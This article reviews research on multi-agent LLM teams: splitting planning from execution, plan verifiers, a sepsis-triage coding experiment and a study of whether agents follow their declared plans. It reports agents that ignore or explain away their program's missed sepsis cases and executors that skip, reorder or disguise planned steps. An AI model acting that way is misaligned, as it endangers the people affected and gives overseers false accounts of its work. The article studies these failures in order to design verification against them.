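*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentCARD, a set of tests that assigns planning and execution to different models. The tests covered all 16 pairings of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.1, along with some smaller open models, on tasks from five domains: general tool use, clinical records, financial documents, mathematics and software repair.

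The same two models can perform very differently when they swap roles. In software repair, GPT-5.4 as planner and MiniMax-M2.7 as executor solved 76.2% of the tasks, compared with 48.1% when the roles were reversed.

To find out which role held a team back, the researchers replaced a weak model with a stronger one in each role. On financial documents, they used two sizes of Qwen3.5:

| Planner | Executor | Correct |
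|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 28.7% |
| Large | Small | 20.0% |
| Small | Large | 60.0% |
| Large | Large | 57.3% |

A better planner had an effect of −8.7 points with the small executor and −2.7 with the large one, an average of −5.7. The same calculation gives +34.3 points for a better executor. On clinical records, a better planner added 29 points and a better executor added 3. Checking plans more carefully is likely to help more in domains like clinical records, where the plan has more effect on the outcome.

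Planning also typically cost about a sixth as much per task as execution, because the executor rereads a growing record of results at every step. In one set of runs on financial documents, the planner wrote 634 tokens per task on average, while the executor read 239,071. A verifier that reads only the task, the tools and the plan therefore adds little to the total cost.

### AgentCARD's plan verifier

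Jiang and colleagues then added a plan verifier in a small pilot, with seven teams on general tool use and one on financial documents. They don't state how many tasks the pilot included. The verifier read the plan before execution, and the planner could revise it up to twice. MiniMax-M2.7 was the executor for every team in this table, including the two teams without a verifier that are shown for comparison.

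| Planner | Verifier | Correct | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | None | 69.9% | Not given |
| GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 | 74.5% | $0.043 |
| GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | $0.039 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 80.4% | $0.042 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | $0.070 |
| GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | 75.3% | $0.050 |

The best team used a different model for each role and cost slightly less than GPT-5.4 planning without a verifier. GPT-5.4 scored no higher when it checked its own plans, and five points lower when the weaker GLM-5.1 checked them. The other three teams each used one model for all three roles, scored between 68.7% and 72.4%, and cost from $0.029 to $0.126 per task.

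The paper's introduction reports a gain of up to 9.4% over the strongest team of two agents. That figure comes from financial documents, where adding a verifier raised one pair's score from 53.3% to 62.7%. The cost was five or six cents per task with or without the verifier. But another pair scored 60.0% on the same test for less than a cent per task. The gain over the best pair was 2.7 points on financial documents and 3.4 on general tool use. Scores in these tests are uncertain by two to three points, so gains this small could be due to chance.

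Jiang and colleagues conclude that a verifier is worth adding only if it could have written a better plan than the planner did. The table fits this rule but includes only two models as planner and verifier. They didn't publish a score on financial documents for the verifier's model planning with the same executor, so the rule is untested there. If the best team's 3.4-point lead over GPT-5.4 planning alone is real, the rule also can't fully explain the results.

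The verifier is prompted to approve any plan that could plausibly work, and to object only to a specific defect that a different plan would fix. The researchers chose this default because earlier work had found that models asked to correct themselves raise too many false alarms. A false alarm triggers another round of planning and can turn a good plan into a worse one. The verifier is told to check whether the plan covers every part of the request, whether each step names a real tool with usable inputs, and whether earlier steps produce what later steps need. It is also told not to object to matters of style or demand exhaustive verification.

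This default makes sense when a bad plan leads to only one failed test question. The flawed database plan, "stop, copy, restart, compare, switch", would probably pass all three checks, since it covers the whole request and restarting the shop doesn't use the output of any earlier step. For a step that can't be undone, the operator should reverse the default, so that the verifier rejects the plan unless it can point to a fact that makes the step safe. Either way, the operator sets the default before the first plan arrives and keeps it for every round.

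### When nobody checks the whole

Dividing the work also creates gaps between the parts. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts the failures of agent teams into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between the agents, and gaps in verification. An experiment in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) shows how such a gap can arise even when every agent cooperates and reviewers look at every piece of work.

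The task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal in this scenario if missed. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, and that alone cost an average of $1,080 across all 100.

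The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each coder. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

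Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program. When they saw that it missed patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job.

Reviews didn't reliably help, whether they were done by separate reviewers for each coder, by the coders for each other, or by the manager. Telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help either. Making every coder personally responsible for safety also didn't close the gap.

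Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked for three of the five models. The only arrangement that worked reliably for all five also had the manager write a document stating the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

The same lesson applies to the three agents that copied, compared and switched the shop's orders without anyone stopping writes. A reviewer for each agent would have found nothing wrong, because each did its own part correctly. One verifier has to be responsible for whether the whole plan reaches the goal, and it has to be able to block the release. In the release loop, it should leave repairs to the planner so that it never approves its own changes. The safety lead in the experiment could make repairs directly, so the result may not fully apply here.

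Agents in a team might also copy each other's mistakes. If a planner sees that the verifier accepted a teammate's flawed plan, it may write its next plan the same way, so one mistaken approval could affect several plans. It seems safer to show each planner only the verdicts on its own plans.

### A released plan may not be followed

An executor may not follow the plan that the verifier accepted. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, from September 2026, measures how often this happens. A model wrote a plan, then chose actions one at a time with the plan in its prompt. A program matched the planned steps to the actions and counted the plan as followed only if every step it could match appeared in the planned order. The agent could take other actions in between.

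| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 35B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld) | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| Using websites (Mind2Web) | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 68% | 42% | 61% |

Agents followed longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek followed 73% of its shortest plans, 39% of those with four or five steps and 10% of those with eight to ten. These rates are roughly what we would expect if the agent skips, reorders or disguises one step in five, regardless of the plan's length. An agent with an 80% chance of following each step would follow 33% of five-step plans and 13% of nine-step ones.

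These percentages are rough, because even people disagree about what counts as following a plan. Two annotators judged 100 of the household runs, and their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If each had called half of the runs faithful, they would have agreed on about two runs in three. The program agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (0.31 and 0.34). A step that names a command and its inputs leaves much less room for disagreement than a vague step such as "look for the mug", which is another reason to require fixed action names in a plan.

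An agent may be right to depart from a plan, since it may have noticed something the planner couldn't know. A plan that looks good can also fail. On the household tasks, a model judge's scores for the plans were almost unrelated to whether the agent succeeded (the correlation never exceeded 0.18).

The surest way to have a plan followed is to have a program hand out the steps in order, so that the executor has no choice. On the household tasks, a fixed plan enforced this way succeeded 56% of the time with DeepSeek, compared with 48% when the plan was only part of the prompt. Enforcement made hardly any difference with Qwen (55% and 54%), but it raised Gemma's success rate from 15% to 52%. DeepSeek's rate rose to 92% when the program ran several candidate plans and kept the best result. An executor can try several plans in a simulated house, but not on a company's only order database.

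An enforced plan can also stop partway through. The agents finished every step of a fixed plan within the allowed number of actions in only 54 to 73% of tasks. If the database plan stops after its first step, the shop stays closed until someone notices. A verifier should therefore check what state the shop would be in if the plan stopped after each step, and who would find out.

### When to check again

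A validator that simulates a plan also produces the list of facts that should hold after each step. During execution, a program can compare this list with the real system. How often it should do so depends on how many resources a check uses and how much harm an undetected error could do.

Suppose a check costs *c*, redoing a step costs *w*, and each step goes wrong with a small probability *d*. Checking after every *m* steps costs *c*/*m* per step. When an error occurs, the executor has to redo everything from the faulty step to the next check, on average (*m* + 1)/2 steps, which adds *dw*(*m* + 1)/2 per step. The total is lowest at

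*m* = √(2*c* / (*dw*))

If a check takes as much compute as a step and 2% of steps go wrong, the best interval between checks is ten steps. If 8% go wrong, it is five. If a program can do the check with a hundredth of the compute a step takes, the operator should check after every step, even at the 2% rate.

The formula assumes that the executor can undo its mistakes. Before a step that it can't undo, the operator should compare the cost of a check with the expected loss. If a lost batch of orders costs $5,000 and the chance of an unnoticed error is one in a thousand, a check is worth up to $5.

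In the correct database plan, the company can still go back after the switch, because writes are off and the old database contains every order. Once writes restart, new orders exist only in the new database, and going back would lose them. The most thorough check therefore belongs just before the restart.

Some events call for a check regardless of the interval between checks. If days have passed since the verifier accepted the plan, the starting facts may no longer hold. If the executor or planner changes the remaining steps, the result is a new plan, which has to go through the release loop. If the real system doesn't match the list of facts, the earlier acceptance no longer applies, because it relied on those facts.

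In the last case, the planner may not need to start again. A program can simulate the remaining steps from the situation it has observed, and if they still reach the goal, the executor can continue. This saves time but can miss an error that has already happened. Suppose an unknown second service turns writes back on after the copy. The program stops the executor and simulates the remaining steps: compare, switch, restart. All three pass, because comparing needs a copy, switching needs a finished comparison, and restarting needs the shop to be switched. The simulation reaches the goal, but the orders that arrived after the copy are still only in the old database. The program has to check the whole run, including the steps already taken, against the rule that writes stay off from the copy to the switch.
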